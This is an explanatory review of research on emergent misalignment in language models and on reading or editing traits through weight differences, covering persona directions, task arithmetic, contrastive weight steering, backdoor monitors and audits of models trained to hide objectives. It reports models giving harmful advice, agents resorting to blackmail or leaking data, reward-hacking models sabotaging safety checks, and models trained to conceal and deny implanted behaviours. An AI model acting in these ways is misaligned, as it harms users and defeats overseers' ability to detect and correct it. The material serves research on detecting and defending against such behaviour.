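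Wang and colleagues also generated incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on any of these sets caused more misalignment than training on insecure code, while training on correct answers to the same questions caused none. When asked for ways to make quick money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

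### A rank-one adapter and a shared direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. Turner's team also produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In models with 14 billion weights, up to 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% were coherent, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

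A rank-one adapter can vary only the strength of the one direction it adds, so it can't add one direction for questions about money and another for questions about politics. The later layers have to turn that same direction into bad advice specific to each subject. Most of the information the misaligned model uses to produce harmful answers must therefore already be in the frozen weights.

In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations over its aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing the direction from many other misaligned models, which had learned from different data, made them more aligned.

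This is stronger evidence than the adapter alone, because LoRA forces a change to be compact, but nothing forced separate training runs to produce the same direction. The agreement isn't complete. Soligo and colleagues also found other directions for particular kinds of misalignment, and when a model had several rank-one adapters, some seemed to specialise in different kinds. Removing the general direction could therefore leave some kinds of misalignment in place.

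Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the rank-one result but did not consistently reproduce another of Turner and colleagues' findings, a sharp turn in the adapter's weights at about the time the model became misaligned during training. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again, and saw a spike of this kind in the first phase, at step 200, but not in the later ones. Across training, such changes in the weights did not consistently match changes in the model's answers.

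### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues went looking for the shared part in the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features, and then narrowed these down:

1. Run the original and the misaligned models on 44 test questions, and find the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and see whether its answers become misaligned.
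3. Subtract the direction from the misaligned models, and see whether their answers improve.

The ten strongest features included several for sarcasm and one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o talk like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, its activation rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

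Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them, along with everything else they tend to say. This also fits the educational control, since a teacher's assistant can write insecure code without being malicious.

The team also used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it carries far less information than a written example. It is therefore more likely that the model already had a misaligned character available than that it built one from the rewards. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

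This means the weight difference might hold only something like a setting for how strongly the model expresses the character. The character would then be stored in weights that fine-tuning hardly changed, and nobody in these studies has located those weights.

Narrow fine-tuning can also produce different characters. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hostility to humans. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. They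 also note that supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

### How easily the change comes undone

Emergent misalignment does not persist well under further training. Wang and colleagues started with the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, then trained it for 35 steps on about 120 answers containing secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead for the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

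Of the two repaired models, the one retrained on good health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice, though unrelated to code, had mostly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, but it left more of the original habit.

Rao and colleagues' experiment suggests that some reversals only look fast. At first, 40 good examples realigned their model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but anyone comparing good and bad examples now has to check for superficial differences between them.

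Standard tests can also miss an incomplete repair. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which treated models passed these tests but became misaligned again when the prompt contained certain cues.

### Task arithmetic

Further training is one way to undo a change. Another is to subtract the change from the weights directly, as in the Hopfield network. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name "task vector" to the weight difference

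τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

and edited models with

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ adds the task, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ removes the task. This is the interesting case, because it moves the weights to values that no training run reached.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" describes a way to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. The researchers fine-tuned the model on very offensive online comments, which made it more toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They scored 1,000 outputs for toxicity and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

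| Model | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8 | 16.4 |

The fifth row is a good example of why specificity matters. That model produced no toxic text because it could no longer produce text.

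The method also worked on image classifiers. Subtracting task vectors reduced one model's average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a general test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Vectors for different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, which helps explain why removing one had little effect on the others. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding task vectors relies on the assumption that they are nearly perpendicular, and the tasks also have to be compatible.

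The subtraction is only approximate here, unlike in the Hopfield network. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether it works because small weight changes have nearly linear effects. Replacing image models with linear approximations made task addition noticeably worse, so linearity can't be the full explanation. However, the linear versions were better at removing tasks.

The size of the edit also matters. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transferred task vectors between different image models. Subtracting a transferred vector at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on the target task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on the controls. At higher strengths, accuracy on the target and control tasks declined together.

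### Subtracting a trait from its opposite

A plain task vector contains everything the model learned from the data, including things the editor didn't intend. Fierro and Roger (2025) deal with this by training two copies of a model, one towards a trait and one against it. They call the method contrastive weight steering. The model writes the training examples itself, under an instruction to be flattering, say, or to be the opposite. The researchers then delete the instruction, fine-tune one copy on each set of answers, and compute

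w = θ₊ − θ₋

which equals the difference between the two task vectors. Adding a multiple of w to the original model should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

Training a second copy helps separate the change in flattery from other changes. Suppose a model has two weights, where the first affects flattery and increasing the second makes answers shorter. Training one copy on flattering answers changes the weights by (3, 2), and training the other on blunt answers changes them by (−1, 2). The second weight changes both times because all the examples are short. Subtracting the plain task vector, (3, 2), would reduce flattery but also make the answers long-winded. Subtracting the contrastive vector, (3, 2) − (−1, 2) = (4, 0), would reduce flattery without affecting length.

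Only what the two sets share cancels out. If the flattering answers had been longer than the blunt ones, as the good financial advice was longer than the bad, w would also contain a change in length.

### Comparison with persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) had already proposed editing traits through activations. *MONICA* (2025) describes their persona vectors as "linear directions in model activation space that represent personality traits". A persona vector, like Soligo and colleagues' direction, comes from comparing activations with and without the trait.

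Fierro and Roger compared persona vectors with weight steering on sycophancy, using test questions unlike those used in training. Persona vectors had surprisingly little effect, and weight steering did better. The gap was largest when the aim was to change the model's answers and not just its tone.

In one test, which resembles CoinRun, they trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, so agreeing with the user and working out the answer earned the same score. They then tested it on problems in which the user was always wrong. Weight steering again did more than activation steering to stop the model from agreeing.

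The test for "evilness" used multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. Activation steering carried over less well to direct answers. When the model reasoned in writing first, activation steering also produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice. Small changes in question format had a surprisingly large effect on both methods.

A weight edit might generalise better than a persona vector because its effect can vary with the prompt. A persona vector always adds the same list of numbers to the activations, but a change D to a weight matrix adds Dx, which depends on the incoming activations x. The edit can therefore have a large effect when a user states an opinion and almost none when nobody has. But the better results could also come from how the direction was found. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts trained weight changes into activation vectors,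 and reports that these control behaviour more accurately than vectors from existing activation methods. If so, some of the advantage is available without editing any weights.

The comparison is also limited because Fierro and Roger's main tests included only one activation method, persona vectors, and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. Activation steering itself has well-known problems. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tried it on 50 behaviours and found that its success depended heavily on the type of behaviour. As steering strength increased, the trait became more pronounced and then faded. More than one direction can work for the same trait, since *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors rival ones built specifically to reduce sycophancy.

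### Watching for a trait during training

Either kind of direction can also be used for monitoring. Fierro and Roger measured the angle between their "evil" weight vector and the weight changes from other training runs. With a few odd exceptions, the angle was smaller for runs on data that causes emergent misalignment, so they could identify those runs without finding a question that made the model misbehave.

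Researchers can also use activations to check training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how strongly each training dataset activates a sycophancy direction, to find which training stages contribute to the trait. Wang and colleagues' toxic feature became noticeably more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed every misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

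This type of monitor only detects traits that someone has already defined. Fierro and Roger also warn that theirs would miss misalignment that a model reasons its way into while running, since training would not have moved its weights towards an evil character. Their method gives one number for a whole training run, while other methods try to identify more specific hidden behaviours from weight differences.

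### Is there a separate place for safety?

If traits have directions in weight space, it might be possible to protect the ones that matter for safety. Several proposed defences identify the directions that safety training changed and stop later fine-tuning from interfering with them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea behind these defences on five models from the Llama and Qwen families.

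They started from two kinds of weight difference, one produced by the developers' general alignment training and the other by taking a model without that training and fine-tuning it only on safe answers. In each, they found the directions that account for most of the change, which together form a subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on useful data (mathematics problems) or harmful data, and kept only the part of each new weight difference that lay inside one of these subspaces.

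The subspace does not appear to be specific to safety, because the mathematics and harmful updates had about the same share of their size inside it. That share was also no larger than for a random subspace. But changes along the subspace's directions had unusually strong effects. Keeping the part of the mathematics update that lay along them improved the model's mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful.

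They also trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change that lay inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and reduced mathematical ability less. They then compared the weight differences from different kinds of training. If harmful training and safety training act on the same subspace, their weight differences should overlap most, but they were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar.

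The three claims in the first section help reconcile this result with the work on shared directions, which it seems to contradict. Soligo and colleagues showed that one direction was sufficient to cause misalignment and that misaligned models depended on it. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a whole subspace was specialised for safety, and found that other learning uses it just as much. A subspace that mostly serves other purposes could still contain a single direction that matters a great deal for safety.

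The narrower training on safe answers was meant to isolate safety, but it gave no cleaner a subspace than general alignment training, which teaches much besides caution. These results count against any defence that assumes the largest changes from safety training are the safety-related ones. They are little evidence on whether a contrastive vector would be more specific, because Ponkshe and colleagues, unlike Fierro and Roger, didn't subtract the weight change from training on the opposite behaviour.

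### A character in conversation and an objective in action

These findings concern traits, mostly ones that appear in a single reply. A model that suggests robbing a bank may be saying what a certain character would say, as an actor can play a murderer, rather than trying to get a bank robbed. An objective would have to show up in what the model does when goals conflict.

A model's statements can be a poor guide to its character. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who gave models harmless business goals and control of email accounts in an invented company. They then created a conflict, for instance by changing the company's direction. Some models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, although they had scored well on ordinary safety tests.

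*AM-Bench* (2026) varied the conditions more systematically, with 35 scenarios and ten recent models. The scenarios threatened the model, gave it an opportunity to misbehave, did both, or did neither. Misbehaviour was usually most common with both and close to zero with neither. In GPT-5.4 mini and nano, however, an opportunity alone sometimes had at least as much effect as both together. Misbehaviour looks more like protecting a goal when it depends on a threat, and more like a habit when any opportunity sets it off.

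Those models were unedited. Wang and colleagues ran the closest test on deliberately changed models, using models that had learned to cheat. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that tampered with the tests meant to check them. A version of o3-mini had learned to do the same through reinforcement learning and cheated about 80% of the time. Both models scored 0% on the conversational test for misalignment. The researchers then gave them tasks in which removing a safety check would help achieve an assigned objective, such as making a system more efficient. Both sabotaged the check more often than comparable models that hadn't learned to cheat.

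So narrow training had changed what these models did when two aims conflicted, and the usual questions had not revealed it. It's less clear what the models were pursuing. They might have prioritized the assigned objective over the safety check, or learned a habit of removing anything that checks their work. Repeating the experiment with no benefit from removing the check could distinguish these explanations. A model pursuing only its objective would leave the check alone, while one with the habit would still remove it.

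Researchers could use the same scenarios to test whether subtracting a trait's weight vector changes more than how a model talks. Fierro and Roger include a similar experiment among those they would most like to see. It would use weight vectors made only from chat data to try to prevent misbehaviour in coding and mathematics environments where the model acts on its own.

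## Reading hidden behaviour from what fine-tuning changed

Fierro and Roger's monitor compares a training run's weight changes with a predefined trait. But an auditor with a finished model may not know which trait to look for, and the model's answers may falsely deny it.

### A blind audit of a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a language model with a hidden objective and asked other people to find the objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters, and reward models can have biases. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit 52 such biases. One was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, so the model might write that August has 31.0 days. They then trained the model to conceal that it was exploiting these biases.

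Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them detected the hidden objective. They can't have done so by comparing the model's weights with those of the original model. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teams had no access to the original under the rules.

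Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that prompts the model to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, because training that taught the assistant to keep a secret may not cover the user's side of the conversation. This technique uses neither weights nor activations.

Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a tool that translates activations into text. One network describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with baseline tools. They could also succeed without the model's training data, unlike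 agents in earlier work. The descriptions sometimes include false details. Since they come from activations, the result also doesn't show that the objective could have been found in the weights.

The audited model is closer to having an objective than most models in this section, because it chooses what a reward model supposedly prefers over what a reader would want. It could still have 52 separate habits rather than a single objective. A model with a single objective should also exploit a new bias after only reading about it.

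### Fifty-six models that deny what they do

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, implanting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some of the behaviours resemble objectives. One model steers conversations so that users become attached to it, and another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others are plainly habits, such as becoming more upbeat as a conversation goes on.

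The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B. Half the models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The other half learned from 3,000 chats demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter to stop this and added its weights to the first. They trained the second adapter either to imitate good answers or with KTO, a method that also learns from bad ones.

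An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had the model continue many varied passages of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but never matched the best tools that only used prompts. On the chat-trained models with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

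The agent sometimes missed a hidden behaviour even when it had the right evidence. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating.

### Singular value decomposition of a weight difference

None of those tools looked at the weight difference itself. The standard way to take one apart is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

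ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u is an output direction, all of length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The singular value σ measures how strongly each term acts, and the term with the largest σ comes first.

For example, SVD splits a weight difference with rows (4, 6) and (6, 4) into one matrix with rows (5, 5) and (5, 5) and another with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The first turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10), so its singular value is 10. The second turns (1, −1) into (−2, 2), so its singular value is 2. Each matrix turns the other's input into zero.

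Suppose the input is (1, 1) when the situation calls for the implanted behaviour, and (1, −1) when someone asks the model about that behaviour. The second matrix then produces the denial. Truncating the difference to rank one keeps only the first matrix. The input (1, 1) still gives (10, 10), but (1, −1) now gives (0, 0), so the denial disappears.

Stable rank measures how much one direction dominates. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which here is (100 + 4)/100 = 1.04. A value near 1 means truncation discards little.

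Applying SVD to the product BA also avoids an ambiguity in a LoRA adapter's two matrices, B and A. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix M, not just one that rescales. The singular directions of BA therefore don't depend on M.

The directions SVD returns need not match the changes the model learned. SVD always returns directions at right angles to each other, but two learned changes can overlap, so the dominant direction may be a mixture of both.

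### Truncating the AuditBench models

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the results of trying this on AuditBench. The researchers had noticed that most matrices in one adapter they examined had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest direction carried the implanted behaviour and that the weaker ones carried the effects of training the model to deny it.

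The researchers truncated every matrix in each adapter to rank one, asked the resulting model 15 questions inviting it to confess unusual habits, and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full adapter, it answered one of the questions with a bland remark about hedging. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different people.

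The method succeeded 85–98% of the time on models trained on documents, but only 18–38% on models trained on chats. It worked well for overt behaviours, such as deferring to users, but poorly for some that appear only in special contexts, such as leaving loopholes in reward functions.

The gap between the document-trained and chat-trained models may have little to do with the weights. Before they were trained not to confess, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the chat-trained models 10.5%, so even perfectly removing that training would leave the chat-trained models rarely confessing. The chat-trained models' adapters also had higher stable ranks, which could mean that the behaviour and the denial were harder to separate.

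AuditBench suits this method unusually well. Each model has one implanted behaviour, and the denial training really is a separate matrix that someone added afterwards. The researchers also tried the method on the adapter from Marks and colleagues' audit, whose stable ranks were much higher:

| Directions kept per matrix | Biases identified, out of ten guesses | Did the investigator suspect reward models? |
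|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

This small, preliminary test on one model came closer than any other work covered here to reading a hidden objective from a weight difference, but the strongest direction revealed nothing.

It is also unclear how much examining the weights helps. AuditBench's plain-text tool succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two kinds of document-trained model, though with a different investigator. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a black-box method, adversarial decoding, that matched rank truncation. Adversarial decoding compares the fine-tuned model's next-word scores with those of a reference model and amplifies the differences. The reference can be a model with a safety prompt, so the method works without the original model.

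Nobody has confirmed the guess that the strongest directions carry the behaviour and the weaker ones carry the denial. Truncation tests only whether the strongest directions are enough to produce a confession. Another test would remove those directions and keep the rest. If the guess is right, the model should lose the behaviour but still deny it.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

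Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its fine-tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each with a different hidden topic. One compared language models to basketball stars when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits, and otherwise answered normally.

They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of these models. At each step they added it to a fine-tuned model, asked the model what topic it had been trained on, and adjusted only the adapter to make the right answer more likely. They tested the adapter on the other 100 models, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5.

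For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 on average, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly and 1.38 for guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did about as well as someone who knew the secret code and could use it in 20 questions. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, which was absent from its training.

A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories. Goel and colleagues then swapped the two adapters:

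| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, direct question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Neither worked on the other's task. This reader doesn't work on kinds of change it wasn't trained on, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would need it to do.

The method also failed to recover the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. The researchers suspect that it is easier to find out what a network can produce than to find the input that triggers it. Someone who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour also can't easily check that an edit has removed it.

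It is uncertain whether any of this counts as reading weights. The adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model and never receives the weight difference as an input. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it mainly interprets the changed weights or the activations they produce.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found the method fragile when the test models came from different training settings. On AuditBench, the adapter had memorised its training models within 300 steps. To address this, they averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours, which supplies new examples without more fine-tuning. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. On a set of ordinary language tasks, it raised the score of an adapter trained on rank-1 changes and tested on rank-64 changes from 3.89 to 4.19 out of 5. The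 test models for these language tasks were new, but descriptions of their tasks had appeared in training, so the result shows that the adapter can handle different weights more than that it can name unfamiliar behaviours.

### LoRAcles: readers that see only the weights

A LoRAcle is a language model that takes another model's adapter weights as input and answers questions about them. Because it does this without running the fine-tuned model, it provides the cleanest test of whether weight differences are readable.

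*LoRAcles* fine-tunes many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains the reader to answer questions about those documents. In one example from the published dataset, also titled *LoRAcles*, the question asks what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer is practical advice on managing asthma. Because nobody has to design a behaviour for each adapter, the researchers could scale up to 100,000 adapters.

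*LoRAcle* documents a reader based on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model and describes how it takes in an adapter's weights. For each of 48 layers, the procedure takes the 16 strongest singular directions at each of seven places where the adapter reads from or writes to the residual stream, the model's running total. This produces 5,376 directions of 2,048 numbers each, which the reader adds to its own activations at placeholder positions in the prompt. The directions must come from the same base model as the reader, which can learn to interpret them because they belong to a space it already uses.

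The documentation includes a control on 181 adapters that the reader had not seen. The reader's loss on the correct answers was 1.80 when it received the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random numbers, and 2.68 with another adapter's directions. The right directions therefore made each word-piece of the correct answer about 2.4 times as likely as another adapter's directions did. If the reader had ignored its input, the three losses would have been equal. The reader still gets some details wrong, such as describing the right event but attaching the wrong name.

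*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench, but results from one released version show how much such scores depend on the test. ceselder reports in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* that at least one of six answers was right for 48.2% of the models, while individual answers scored only 13.1% on average. The 48.2% probably overstates performance because it comes from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench. A second evaluation with the same number of directions gave 35.7%. Grading against loosely worded descriptions of the behaviours can inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

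This reader's score fell to 8.9% when it was given only the strongest direction from each matrix. Rank truncation, which involves running the truncated model and asking it questions, did far better with much the same information. The two tests used different graders and prompts, but they suggest that a behaviour can be present in a few directions and still be hard to identify from those directions alone.

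*LoRAcles* reports some success at describing triggers that have a meaning, unlike the random digits that Goel and colleagues' adapters failed on. It also warns that LoRAcles often hallucinate and currently report only the most prominent change.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use weight differences to flag unusual inputs rather than to produce a description. For the last matrix in each layer's attention block and the last in its feed-forward block, they compute the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change. While the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values so far. They flag any input that falls outside this range for at least one direction, then widen the range to include it.

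If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the false alarm rate across t directions is at most about 2t/n, because the latest input has a 1/n chance of having the highest value on a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. The measured rates were below 1% in all the backdoor tests.

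A backdoor here means a secret trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine settings, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to prompts with triggers. In the ninth, it flagged 66.67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats used to set the ranges.

Five of the models acquired their backdoors through reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two others on these five models. One measures how much the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's, and the other, BEAT, uses only the model's outputs. The figures are the percentages of triggered prompts detected, with a false alarm rate of 2% or less.

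| Model | Weight directions | Activation difference | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.72 | 97.44 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 100.00 | 96.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 100.00 | 11.50 | 31.95 |
| 4 | 100.00 | 51.76 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 100.00 | 19.81 | 7.99 |

The weight difference is useful here because the researchers could use it to identify which directions to monitor before anyone had seen a trigger. Methods that learn from activations need examples of the triggered behaviour. However, the monitor can detect a backdoor only if someone triggers it during monitoring.

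The directions also affect what the models do. Zhong and Raghunathan used them to steer a model that developers had fine-tuned to remove hazardous knowledge, and recovered 76.92% of its original performance on a biology test. The fine-tuning had apparently blocked access to the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

They also examined three instruction-tuned models that developers had released for general use. A language model summarised the chats that produced the most extreme values on each direction. The summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B pointed to emoji, and when tested, the model used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Finding this unplanned habit is more impressive than recovering one the experimenters had planted. However, the method gave none of OLMo's directions a political label, although political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the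 training data sampled. The researchers suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### From a short fine-tune to a full training run

All these methods depend on the original model. Rank truncation and LoRAcles subtract its weights, and Goel and colleagues need it to make their training examples. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

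When an objective develops over a whole training run, the starting point for comparison is a set of random weights. Subtracting those from the final weights leaves the language, facts and skills the network learned along with the objective. A developer who saves copies during training could compare the weights from before and after a particular stage, but would have to know roughly when the objective appeared. If it developed gradually, no single comparison would isolate it.

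The implanted behaviours are also easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each one into an adapter in a single pass through data about that behaviour, and they warn that problems which emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from reinforcement learning are almost full-rank, so its effects may not be concentrated in one dominant direction. Watch the Weights provides some evidence against this concern, since its method caught backdoors from reinforcement learning and from training that changed every weight. However, a backdoor gives a monitor a sharp signal that appears only with the trigger. An objective that influences most of a model's decisions might never produce an unusual activation, because its effects would be part of the normal range.

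Rescaling ReLU units can also change which behaviour truncation keeps. Suppose an implanted behaviour acts through one unit with a singular value of 10, and the denial through another with a singular value of 2. Making the first unit's outgoing weights ten times smaller by rescaling it in both the original and the fine-tuned model lowers its singular value to 1. Both models behave as before, but truncation to rank one now keeps the denial instead of the implanted behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to compare fine-tuned copies of one model, which share the same scaling, but not separately trained base models.

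Naming a behaviour does not show that a model pursues an objective. In AuditBench, a guess is correct if it matches the description of what the researchers implanted, whether that was a habit or something more like a goal. A stricter test could use many agents trained like the one in CoinRun, with a reward that fits two objectives equally well. If different agents learned different objectives, a reader could examine how each agent's weights had changed since an earlier checkpoint and predict where that agent would go once the coin moved.

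## Language models that read and rewrite the weights of other networks

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post titled *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had given the weights of small networks, as rows of numbers, to GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. They asked Astra in plain English what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. They called this weight-space programming. LoRAcles also take weights as input, but researchers train them specifically for that task.

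*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the eight experiments. Astra named the game that each of four small networks played, without tools or a list of candidates. It was also given the controller of a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Astra also raised the score of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of that model's weights.

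Takehi and colleagues called these results early. They attempted most of the tasks between one and four times and reported few controls. Other researchers added more over the following weeks.

### A repair that added no mathematics

Before the edit, Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to repeat itself, and 93.0% of its MATH-500 answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Astra had a Python workspace and could run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to one direction that the feed-forward blocks in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. It then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of each block's output matrix, which changed 131,072 weights in total. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the session took about 20.3 hours.

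After the edit, only 33.1% of answers reached the limit. The model's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. Finishing more answers would explain that rise, but better mathematics wouldn't.

Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and got no meaningful gain. According to the Russian news article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that an edit could remove. Kundu repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor, and Gemma's score changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2).

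The edit to Qwen therefore removed an obstacle to a skill the model already had. Editing an objective might likewise work only if the network already has a concept of the new target. Wentworth's proposal assumes that it does, and nothing here suggests that a small edit could supply a missing concept.

### Telling a sycophantic model from an honest one

The result closest to finding a learned objective concerns sycophancy, which is a trait rather than an objective. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of fine-tuned Gemma models and asked which model in each pair was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded on all three pairs when it could write its own prompts and see the models' attention patterns, which show how much each attention head draws on each earlier word-piece. These patterns are activations, so Astra needed to see the models running.

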